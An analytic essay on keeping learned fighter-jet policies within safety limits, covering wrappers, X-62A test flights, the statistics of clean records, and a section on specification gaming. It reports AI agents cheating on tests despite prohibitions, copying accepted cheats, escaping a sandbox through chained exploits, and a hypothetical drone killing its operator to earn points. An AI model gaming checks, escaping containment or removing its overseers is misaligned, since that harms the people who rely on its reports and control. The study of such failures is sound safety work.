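With κ = 0.05 per foot and both margins at 100 feet, h is about 86 feet, so the wrapper intervenes earlier when two limits are close at once. This prevents some conflicts, but it can't create a safe command for an aircraft already caught between the deck and an opponent descending on it.

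With limits on firing, the safe command is no longer available after launch. If the software recognises mid-flight that the target is a school bus, the missile still has to come down somewhere, and in a town every available impact point may break a limit.

### How the wrapper itself can fail

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, examined a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A wrapper would prevent collisions and enforce a geofence. The method involves working out what could go wrong if each signal between components were present, absent, early, late, or of the wrong duration. The table groups the failures that concern the wrapper.

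| Failure | Example | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Missed correction | A command that crosses the geofence passes unchanged | Warn the safety pilot and switch control automatically |
| Unsafe correction | The wrapper's manoeuvre overstresses the aircraft | Keep corrections within structural, flight and human limits |
| Needless correction | The wrapper changes a safe command | Activate only when necessary |
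| No output, or no safe output | The wrapper develops a fault | Follow a contingency plan |
| Wrong or missing data | Satellite navigation or a data link drops out | Check that values are plausible; follow a contingency plan if uncertainty is too great |
| Unsuitable starting point | The test begins too close to the fence to turn away | Check the limits before sending them to the wrapper |

The automatic switch to the pilot works only if the wrapper detects its own failure. A wrapper that received a false position would calculate a safe margin, pass the policy's command and report no error. In the planned design, the airframe sends the same position reports to the policy, the wrapper, the pilot and a separate monitor that tracks variables such as speed and angle of attack. That monitor could catch a loss of control but would not detect a crossed geofence. The pilot could check the position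 by looking outside, and the plan allowed flights only in daylight and good weather.

Hobbs and colleagues say that designers should set acceptable rates for the wrapper's missed and needless corrections. Their plan assumed that there was no adversary and that the lead aircraft flew a planned manoeuvre. An enemy could cause several of the listed failures, for instance by jamming the data link.

### Human crews face the same problem

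People misidentify targets too, as supporters of autonomous weapons can point out. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi gunships and shot them down, killing 26 people, as Newdick recounts. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) describes the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 as a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident. On 4 December 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the preliminary finding in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

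In the best-documented recent case, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea in December 2024 and hit one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's IFF system and data link had been failing for weeks, but the crew believed both were working and thought all friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged the jets as unknown, then took them for hostile missiles. The officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us".

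Given these cases, it is unreasonable to require that a machine never misidentify a target, since no crew could meet that standard. The cases do not show whether a policy would do better, because counts of shootdowns leave out the times a crew correctly held fire, and several of these crews relied on software for their view of the situation.

Software would have removed some of the causes of the Gettysburg's friendly-fire shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes it to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup among the crew and poor cohesion across the group. A release gate could also have acted on a cease-fire signal in a fraction of a second, if someone had sent one. But it would have received the same faulty IFF and data-link information as the crew. Unlike crews, which differ from one another,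 identical copies of a policy will also make the same mistake in the same conditions, so an enemy who finds that mistake once can use it against every copy.

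## Flight tests of learned policies and what they can prove

Learned policies began flying a real fighter in December 2022. Over 16 days that month, AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Agents from Air Combat Evolution (ACE) flew close-range dogfights, and agents from the laboratory's own project fought at long range. The laboratory reports that both groups stayed within real airspace boundaries. All the opponents were simulated, so no agent could yet endanger another aircraft.

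### The dogfights of September 2023

ACE's agents first fought a human pilot in the air in September 2023. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the fights seven months later. Officials would not say who won. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the fullest official account. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (probably their closing speed).

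DARPA said the AI broke no training rules during the campaign, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. This is a big change from 2020, when the winning agent sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent.

The statement is weaker evidence about separation than it appears, because the agents never came near the limit. Their closest pass was at 2,000 feet, four times the 500 feet that the pilots' rules require. The agents may have learned to keep a wide margin, or the testers may have chosen starting positions that kept the aircraft apart. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right, or what an agent would do if it could win only by going inside 500 feet.

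The number of relevant flights is also uncertain. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* counts 21 flights from December 2022 through September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before the dogfights. On either account, many of the 21 had no human opponent.

### Safety trips and safety pilots

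Engineers proved the X-62A's protective system in the late 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that things still seem to be going badly for a moment after a trip and then slowly improve. The team did not change this system when it upgraded the aircraft for AI. Gray credits it with keeping the risk of every test no higher than that of an ordinary F-16 flight.

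The safety pilot can also switch off the experimental controller by hand. Kohler reports that pilots never had to do so during the dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, ACE's programme manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots never had to take control from the AI in the earlier flights.

Both statements cover only the pilots' own interventions, not automatic trips, and there appears to be no public count of trips. A trip acts before the aircraft crosses a limit, so an agent could have caused one on every flight and still have a record with no violations. The 200 limits that trigger trips also only partly overlap with the training rules. Many of the limits presumably protect the airframe, for instance from excessive g-force, while the training rules mostly govern what a pilot does around other aircraft.

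The flights are therefore evidence that the policies respected limits in the first sense, that testers saw no violation. This is close to what the programme meant by trust. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told Defense One that trust meant achieving the objectives of a dogfight while complying with the norms that pilots follow.

Evidence for the second meaning, that a wrapper prevents violations, comes mostly from the trip system's long service, since nobody has published how often it had to intervene while a learned policy was flying. Valpiani did tell The Debrief that the aircraft's safety features had been "instrumental" in letting the team take more technical risk.

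The unused safety switch is modest evidence for the third meaning, that the policy does not attempt violations. An experienced pilot in the cockpit saw nothing alarming enough to stop. But a pilot cannot see the commands an agent would have given a second after a trip, and software between the agent and the controls may have altered other commands. Testing this claim for any policy behind a wrapper would require a log of the commands the policy requested.

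### How the training rules reached the agents

In 2020 the agents had no training rules to learn. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who then managed ACE, acknowledged in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that both aircraft "routinely" broke the separation and gun-angle rules.

Ben Bell, the developer of Heron Systems' agent, told Aviation Week that in earlier trials its agents had gone through the hard deck, which was part of the game, almost half the time when defending. Heron aimed for zero deck losses in the final. In the last fight the human pilot, Banger, took the combat down towards the deck, apparently to exploit the old weakness, and the agent stayed above it. Five fights are too few to establish a low rate of deck losses, but the agents clearly improved a great deal once the team worked on this limit.

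In February 2021, a simulated contest of two aircraft against one introduced a new limit, which forbids a shot when a friendly aircraft might be in the way. A policy that has only fought alone has had no chance to learn this limit. AIAA's *DARPA Tests AI Dogfighting in Two-Versus-One Simulations* (2021) quotes Javorsek as saying that the contest let his team assess how agents handled such restrictions on a clear avenue of fire.

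Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane", and that the team then added these structural limits before live flights.

By the time the agents flew, the rules were in at least two places. One was the software framework that connected every agent to the aircraft, written by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). APL states that its team implemented training rules and safety protocols while building the framework, and that it monitored the rules in software before the Air Force Secretary's flight in May 2024. It does not say whether the framework could block a command or only recorded violations and raised an alarm. If the framework could block commands, it was a wrapper and was partly responsible for the clean record.

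Engineers also added limits during training. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies whose agents flew, gives the best example. Test pilots complained that the agent closed in too fast for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to range, and engineers added it to the training. Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety on later flights.

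Shield AI also gives the conditions for stopping a fight, including flying below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Both limits are stricter than the ordinary rules for pilots. If the agents trained with these stricter limits, this would be a practical example of tightening the training limit and would help explain why no pass came closer than 2,000 feet.

Shield AI says its goal is "near-zero" safety violations together with a kill rate above 90 per cent in fights that begin from an offensive position. DARPA reported zero violations. The two are compatible because a developer can see a few violations in millions of simulated fights and none in a short flight campaign. No developer has published the rewards used to train the policies it flew, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule was a penalty that the reward for a good enough shot could outweigh, a condition that ended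 the training fight, or a constraint outside the policy.

### The newest flights

In autumn 2025, students at the Test Pilot School flew learned agents that tried to evade simulated missiles. The project, Have Remy, became public in February 2026. Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied physics, and at least five flew in about six live flights, according to Aerospace America. Lockheed Martin reported over 100 test points, according to The Aviationist.

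Each run ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the agent exceeded the safety parameters. The crew then took over. Aerospace America gives no figure for how often the agent exceeded the safety parameters. Lockheed Martin announced that the agents transferred well from simulation to flight but, unlike DARPA in 2024, did not publicly claim that they broke no limits.

An agent surprised the crew by banking right to turn left. It pushed the nose away, which put the aircraft through a wide outside turn under negative g and left the crew floating in their straps. First Lieutenant James Wang, who was on board, called the flight "extremely nauseating". A human pilot would rarely choose that turn, so a list of limits based on human habits might not cover it, but a limit on negative g would.

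In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Search had objected a year earlier that tests on the aircraft involved no real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The new flights address only the lack of real sensors. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) reports that in a parallel programme, also in April 2026, the school tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft inside limits set by the user, but it gives no results.

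In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a new autonomy kit. Pilots remain in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general at DARPA, said that many hard questions remained about how far anyone can trust AI in combat.

"AI agent" can mean a learned policy, hand-written rules or a mixture. The agents in ACE and Have Remy learned by trial and error. The announcements of the April and July flights do not specify how the agents worked, so those flights may not be evidence about learned policies.

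The clearest case for uncrewed aircraft is still a July 2023 flight in which a machine-learning agent flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet drone, for three hours over Florida. Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* says the flight proved a "multi-layer safety framework" but does not describe the layers. If a safety system trips on an uncrewed aircraft, there is no pilot in the cockpit to take control.

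According to The Aviationist, newer combat drones such as Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A are planned to taxi, take off, patrol between preset waypoints and land by themselves. Conventional software can do all of this, so such flights provide little evidence about a policy that has learned to fight.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a policy breaks a limit with probability p on each flight, and the flights are independent. The chance of n flights without a violation is

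(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians take the largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time, and call it the 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 21 flights without a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the violation rate per flight is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or about 13 per cent. A policy that broke a limit on one flight in eight would still complete 21 flights without a violation about 6 per cent of the time.

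| Clean trials | Upper bound on violation rate | Chance of a violation in 100 more trials at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost certain |
| 21 | 13% | Almost certain |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The table gives only the upper bounds that a clean record supports, so the true violation rate may be much lower. Showing that a policy breaks a limit less than once in 10,000 flights takes about 30,000 flights without a violation. That would take roughly 1,200 years at ACE's pace of 21 flights in ten months. A single violation raises the requirement to about 47,400 flights.

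Counting fights instead of flights lowers the bound, because each flight contained several fights. If there were ten per flight, 21 flights would give 210 trials and a bound of 1.4 per cent per fight. But fights on the same flight share the weather, the opponent and often the software, so they are not independent. A rough correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of fights per flight and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.3, the 210 fights count as about 57 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 5 per cent.

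The calculation also assumes that future flights resemble the tested ones. ACE's opponents were test pilots flying to an agreed plan, and an enemy would fly differently. Flights against cooperative pilots, however many there are, can't bound the violation rate against someone who is trying to cause violations.

### Why changing the software weakens the count

ACE's team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of its software per flight. *Flying* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. Valpiani told *Defense One* that crews could switch between versions of the same agent during a flight.

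This was good engineering and probably made the agents safer, but each version may have a different violation rate. If the 21 flights had used 21 versions, the 13 per cent bound would apply to their average rate. The last version would have only one clean flight, so the bound on its own rate would be 95 per cent.

The earlier flights count as evidence about the last version if no change made the policy worse. That is a reasonable assumption for many repairs to ordinary code, but retraining changes all the weights at once and can undo something the policy had learned. The Lockheed Martin agent that went from no deck losses to three after one more day of training may be an example, although chance could also explain it. Some of ACE's 100,000 lines must also have been unrelated to the policies.

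A developer who restarts the count after each repair creates a different bias. If the true rate is 10 per cent and the repairs achieve nothing, the developer will still get 21 clean flights in a row after about 81 flights on average. DARPA's claim covers its whole campaign, so it does not have this bias, but a manufacturer's claim might if it covers only the flights since the latest update.

Unchanged software can behave differently on another computer. In some of Lockheed Martin's simulated fights, differences of about a millionth between graphics processors changed who won. Pope and colleagues suspect that the processors round numbers differently but did not confirm it.

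To fix this, they cut the observations to six decimal places and the commands to two. This removes most of the differences, but not all. If one processor computes 0.349999 and the other 0.350001, the shortened commands are 0.34 and 0.35. With outputs a millionth apart and steps of 0.01, about one command in 10,000 would differ. The agent gives four commands fifty times a second, or 10,000 in 50 seconds, so on average the two processors' commands would first differ about 50 seconds into a fight. Commands already at their maximum or minimum would differ less often.

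Rounding affects the replay of a single fight more than an average over many. An engineer who has fixed a particular dive may not be able to reproduce it on the aircraft's computer. Over thousands of fights, rounding should turn about as many wins into losses as losses into wins, so the overall violation rate may hardly change, though this still needs to be checked on the hardware that will fly.

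### Searching for violations in simulation

Since nobody can fly 30,000 test fights, most of the evidence about rare violations has to come from simulation. Simulating random fights is easy, but it is an inefficient way to find these violations. If a violation needs three independent conditions at once, each with a 1 in 100 chance, it will appear on average once in a million fights.

An adversarial search looks for the violation directly. A second program controls the opponent, the starting positions or the wind, and receives reward for reducing the smallest safety margin in the fight:

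minimise, over everything the adversary controls, min over t of h_safe(t)

Here h_safe is the height to spare after the best pull-up, as in the earlier calculation of the safe set. The search can use the margin to measure whether it is getting closer to a violation, even before one occurs. An adversary that reduces the margin from 900 feet to 300 can refine what it did, whereas random testing would record only two fights without a violation.

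Heron trained its agent against a league of 102 other agents, and Shield AI describes a league in which opponents keep improving. But those opponents were rewarded for winning. An opponent rewarded only for forcing the agent below the hard deck would be a much harsher test of that limit.

If the search finds a violation, that proves the policy can break a limit in the simulated aircraft, and engineers can examine how it happened. Finding none is weaker evidence, because a better search might still find one. New adversaries beat Go programs that had already trained against earlier attacks. The search also can't show how often violations happen, because it deliberately creates unusual fights.

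Rare-event simulation does estimate a rate. One method, called splitting, breaks an unlikely event into steps that are each fairly likely. For the hard deck, it might work like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 fights and save the state of each one in which the margin falls below 1,000 feet. Suppose 100 do.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random wind and opponent behaviour, and save those in which the margin falls below 500 feet. Suppose 100 do again.
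3. Repeat for a margin of 200 feet, and then for an actual violation.

If one run in ten passes each of the four stages, the estimated rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The 4,000 runs give a typical error of about 19 per cent of the estimate, if the stages behave ideally. Ordinary simulation would need about 280,000 fights to be as accurate. A related method, importance sampling, simulates dangerous conditions more often and then gives each resulting violation a smaller weight.

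Both methods need realistic probabilities for the wind, the sensor errors and the opponent's tactics. Engineers can measure the first two, but an enemy doesn't use each tactic at a stable rate and will use one more often if it works. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore applies only to opponents who behave like the simulated ones.

The simulator is the other weak point. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* quotes Javorsek warning in 2021 that earlier efforts had proved brittle outside simulation because some solutions relied on digital artefacts. After the flights, Hefron still reported gaps between simulated and real tests, and Shield AI wrote that the two "do not match one-to-one". If the simulator leaves out a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights, running more simulated fights will not reveal it.

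Live flights are most useful here for checking the simulator. Engineers can compare the predicted and actual paths on every flight, which gives them thousands of measurements instead of just a violation count of zero. They can also fly the worst cases found by an adversarial search with the hard deck raised to 10,000 feet, so that flying below it does no harm.

### Checking the network by proof

Engineers use verification to try to prove that a network behaves a certain way for every input in a given range. For example, they might try to prove that the policy commands a strong pull-up whenever the aircraft is below 1,500 feet and sinking fast.

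The simplest method works through the network unit by unit, calculating a range that must contain each unit's output. Pope and colleagues used units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. If the input to one of these units is 2x − y, with x and y each between 0 and 1, then the input lies between −1 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 2. Repeating this calculation for every later unit gives guaranteed limits on the final command.

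These ranges are often too wide. Suppose two units both output x, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and the next unit subtracts one output from the other. The true answer is always 0, but the computed range is −1 to 1. The method may then fail to prove that a safe network is safe. Exact methods avoid this by considering each unit's on and off cases separately, but each additional unit can double the number of combinations.

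The best-known early success in checking networks was Reluplex, a tool that Stanford researchers used in 2017 on the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 units and five inputs, and some of the checks took many hours. Newer tools are far faster, but Lockheed Martin's networks were also far larger, with 12,288 units in each flying policy and another 7,168 in the selector.

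A proof about one command also covers only a small part of what a hard deck requires. Whether the aircraft stays above 1,000 feet depends on a long sequence of commands, the aircraft's response to each, and what the opponent does in between. One second of flight involves fifty passes through the network, or about 614,000 unit evaluations. The proof must also allow for rounding on the aircraft's processor, since a limit proved in exact arithmetic with no margin may be exceeded by a millionth when the processor rounds.

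For now, verification is better suited to narrow properties of a policy, such as never pushing the nose down when the aircraft is below a certain height, than to a complete guarantee.

### Standards for the wrapper

Existing rules for aviation software don't fit neural networks well. Under DO-178C, the main standard in civil aviation, developers of critical software trace code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise that code. The code that runs a network is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and one flight exercises nearly all of it. The weights determine the network's behaviour, but no requirement describes them individually. Valpiani told reporters in 2024 that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft under machine-learned control, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

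Runtime assurance pairs a function too complex to certify in the usual way with a monitor that can switch control to a backup. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes a practice called F3269 for aircraft that use this approach. Developers mainly have to prove that the monitor and the backup are safe, rather than the complex function. The X-62A's safety trips work in much the same way, with a human pilot as the final backup.

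Research on wrappers for learned policies has begun to produce suitable evidence. Molnar and colleagues put their wrapper around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulation of the X-62A built from flight data. After some tuning, the wrapper kept the simulated aircraft inside its limits. The 2024 Guardrails flights tested a wrapper on the real aircraft, but a human pilot gave the commands. No published flight test has yet combined a learned policy, a modern wrapper and a full count of interventions.

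That count could greatly reduce the number of trials needed to support a strong claim. Suppose the aim is still fewer than one violation in 10,000 flights. If the policy needs the wrapper on at most 1 flight in 100, and the wrapper fails on at most 1 trip in 100, the combined rate is at most 1 in 10,000. About 370 flights without a trip would support the first figure, and 370 deliberately provoked trips without a failure would support the second, with 95 per cent confidence in both together. The total is 740 trials instead of 30,000. The software would have to stay fixed throughout, and the provoked trips would have to resemble the situations the policy gets into, including those an opponent forces on it.

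## How far the parallel with specification gaming goes

Flight tests of learned policies are scarce, but researchers have documented many other learned systems that scored well by doing something their designers did not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples. If a fighter policy that breaks a limit is another example, research on the other systems, including today's language models, is relevant to weapons too.

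### Two examples from simple control tasks

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

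In the other example, which Krakovna and colleagues recount, a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

Shaped rewards can create such loopholes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that it pays only for a change in some measure of progress Φ:

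extra reward for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is the distance covered along the race course and γ is 1. A boat that circles back to where it started gains and loses the same amount, so the reward from Φ adds up to zero over the lap. But the boat can collect points for targets again on every lap. Lockheed Martin's aiming reward was also repeatable, since the agent received it for every step with its nose on the opponent.

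Krakovna and colleagues attribute these failures to the specification, not the learning algorithm. A weak algorithm might never discover the lagoon, but a better one will, so mistakes in the objective matter more as algorithms improve.

### Unstated limits, priced limits and unforeseen routes

Sometimes a policy crosses a limit because nobody stated it. Agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials made head-on gun attacks, which the game's published rules did not forbid. Similarly, nothing in the boat's score required it to finish the race. The fix is to add the missing rule, as the Air Combat Evolution team did before the live flights.

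A limit can also fail because the designer wrote it as a penalty in the objective, as Lockheed Martin did with altitude. It is debatable whether a policy that breaks the limit and incurs the penalty is gaming anything, because it optimizes the objective as written. Restating the rule won't fix this. The designer has to take the limit out of the objective and enforce it separately, for instance in a wrapper.

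The hardest failure to prevent occurs when the rule is correct but the system finds a route that the rule's writers did not foresee. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The grader's filter blocked four commands that could be used to cheat. One agent found that it could still redefine a theorem's symbols, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

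No published flight result is clearly the same kind of case as the Lean example. The closest is the hypothetical policy that learns which viewing angles make a classifier label targets hostile, which would lead the gate to apply a correct rule to a wrong label.

The deck losses are harder to classify because the published counts do not separate bad flying, such as misjudged dives, from cases where the policy traded altitude for a shot because of how the reward was weighted. A developer could tell them apart by doubling the reward for a shot and retraining. If deck losses rose, the policy was trading altitude for shots. At Lockheed's loss rate of 0.8 per cent, detecting a doubling of deck losses would take about 2,900 simulated fights with each reward. It would also take several training runs, since the counts varied from one version to the next.

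### The drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known story of a weapon gaming its objective describes something that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the society's report of the talk. According to that report, a simulated drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on whether to strike. The operator sometimes refused permission, so the drone killed the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

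The story spread widely. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the society added a correction to its website on 2 June. In it, Colonel Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", he said, because he considered the outcome plausible anyway. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run such a simulation.

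The story is therefore no evidence about how any real system behaves. As an illustration of a price it is sound, though it depends on a detail that most retellings skip. Suppose there are ten sites worth one point each, and the operator would forbid attacks on three of them. The drone's score then depends on what the software does when no order arrives:

| What the drone does | Silence counts as permission | The drone needs a "yes" for each site |
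|---|---|---|
| Leaves the operator alone | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator, no penalty | 10 | 0 |
| Kills the operator, penalty of 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Destroys the tower | 10 | 0 |

If silence counts as permission, the drone gains three points by killing the operator, and a penalty of 5 for doing so only shifts the attack to the tower. If every shot needs a "yes", the same optimiser can no longer score once it cuts the link, so it has a reason to keep the operator alive and connected. Colonel Hamilton described a human who gave the final decision, which sounds like the second design, but the drone's behaviour makes sense only under the first. The War Zone raised a similar problem, asking whether the drone could rewrite its own parameters and why it would "lose points" for attacking friendly forces when a geofence or some other block could have prevented such attacks.

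The training would also have needed a simulator in which the operator and the tower had positions and the drone could destroy them. The drone would have had to try this by chance before it could learn that doing so increased its reward.

Even if the drone needs a "yes" from the operator, it still gets more reward when the operator approves more sites. A policy that controlled the camera could learn which pictures get approval.

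### What language-model agents do with a prohibition

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by writing commands, reading the results and writing more commands. Researchers usually call specification gaming by these agents reward hacking or cheating. Unlike a flight policy, such an agent can read a prohibition in plain words, so experimenters can measure whether the prohibition works.

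In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models programming problems with faulty tests. The models could cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or altering the test files. Each condition in the table covers 360 runs.

| What the agent received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| No rule | 23.6% |
| A short instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
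| A tool for reporting faulty tests, but no rule | 15.0% |
| A written policy naming the forbidden acts | 9.7% |
| The written policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

A specific prohibition helps, and it helps more when the agent has something permitted to do instead. With both measures, only two of the eight models, both Gemini models, still cheated. The rates apply only to models that were already prone to cheating, because Gomez had dropped six others that cheated in fewer than 8 per cent of the first tests. The study also used only nine faulty problems.

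Other experiments found weaker effects. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a prompt that stressed valid methods cut cheating by about 6 percentage points from a rate above 50 per cent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rate in all five models tested, but never to zero.

The social setting can influence agents' behaviour more than an explicit rule does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, again on programming problems with a faulty test. Every agent's instructions forbade cheating and told it to stop and explain if it could not finish the task honestly. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. When agents could read a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted, 94 per cent of those that saw it cheated too.

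Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who later saw those cheats in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to start the cheating. Of 68 agents who read it while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read it. The agents learned from the sentence what earned success, though the same instructions still prohibited cheating.

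That result fits how these systems work. In the notation π(a|s), a prohibition in the prompt is part of s, the situation the network observes. It makes forbidden actions less likely, by an amount that depends on training and the rest of the prompt, but unlike action masking, it cannot rule them out.

Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and most began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Models also differed a great deal, and a clean record on one kind of task is evidently a poor guide to another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's study and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents and found that the same model opened a forbidden proof archive or otherwise cheated in 62 per cent of the mathematical research tasks. Its overall rate there was still the lowest of the nine,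 at 11.2 per cent, and the highest was 77.9 per cent.

These rates show that agents often break a clear prohibition when a task tempts them to. They don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because all the tasks were built to offer a temptation.

### Where the parallel breaks down

A flight policy has far fewer ways to commit a violation than these agents have. The Lockheed Martin agent could only set four flight controls. If three of them run from −1 to 1 and the throttle from 0 to 1, in increments of 0.01, there are about 820 million possible commands at each time step. The size of that number hardly matters, because the same equations of motion predict how each command affects the aircraft's height. A wrapper can use them to check any command, including one that nobody anticipated.

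No such equation exists for a line of computer code. Someone protecting a test file from a language-model agent has to anticipate that the agent might edit the file, replace the program that reads it, copy the answers from somewhere else, or find another way around the protection. Such an agent usually runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, but sandboxes can fail. Gomez recounts that OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, faced with tasks that were impossible as configured, looked for workarounds and chained several unknown software vulnerabilities to break into another company's AI platform.

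There is also no sign that a flight policy represents the people who supervise it. The inputs Pope and colleagues describe cover the two aircraft, not an operator, a referee or a wrapper. Language models, by contrast, represent a good deal about their users. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models that cheated showed awareness that users did not intend this, and disavowed cheating strategies when asked.

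This difference affects how far test results can be trusted. A policy is a fixed function of its inputs, so it can behave differently in a test and on a real mission only if its inputs differ. Engineers can check a flight policy's list of inputs for giveaways, such as coordinates that occur only on the test range. A language-model agent, by contrast, reads whole documents, any of which may suggest that it is being tested. In CheatBench, at least, agents that said they suspected a test cheated no less than the others, so their suspicion did not make the results look better than they should.

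Contagion of the kind Vaid found also requires a way for behavior to spread between agents. A flight policy can't pick up behavior from other agents in service if its weights are frozen and it doesn't take their records as input. It could do so in retraining if the new data included flights that scored well by breaking a limit and the scoring missed the violation.

### The case that it is the same problem

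Someone who takes the parallel more seriously can point out that the boat and the robot arm were also narrow systems, with only a few controls and no knowledge of their designers, and they still found the loopholes. On this view, limiting a system's actions changes the form the gaming takes but doesn't remove its cause, which is that training adjusts the system over millions of trials towards whatever scores well.

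A system also doesn't need any idea of an overseer to deceive one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was trained on human judgements to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, which made the evaluator think it was grasping. The reward depended on what a person saw, and the system found that weakness by trial and error, the same way the lagoon was found.

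The same pressure acts on a wrapper. If a wrapper is wrong in one state out of 100,000, a flight campaign will probably never reveal it. A training run of 20 million steps could pass through such states about 200 times, and if crossing the limit there increases the reward, the algorithm will shift the policy towards them. The designer can penalise these crossings in training because the simulator has the true altitude, but that doesn't help with an error that the simulator and the wrapper share.

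CheatBench offers some support for the worry about capability. On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat than newer models did, and acted on a smaller share of those they found. However, two models are a small sample, and the newer models differ from them in more than capability.

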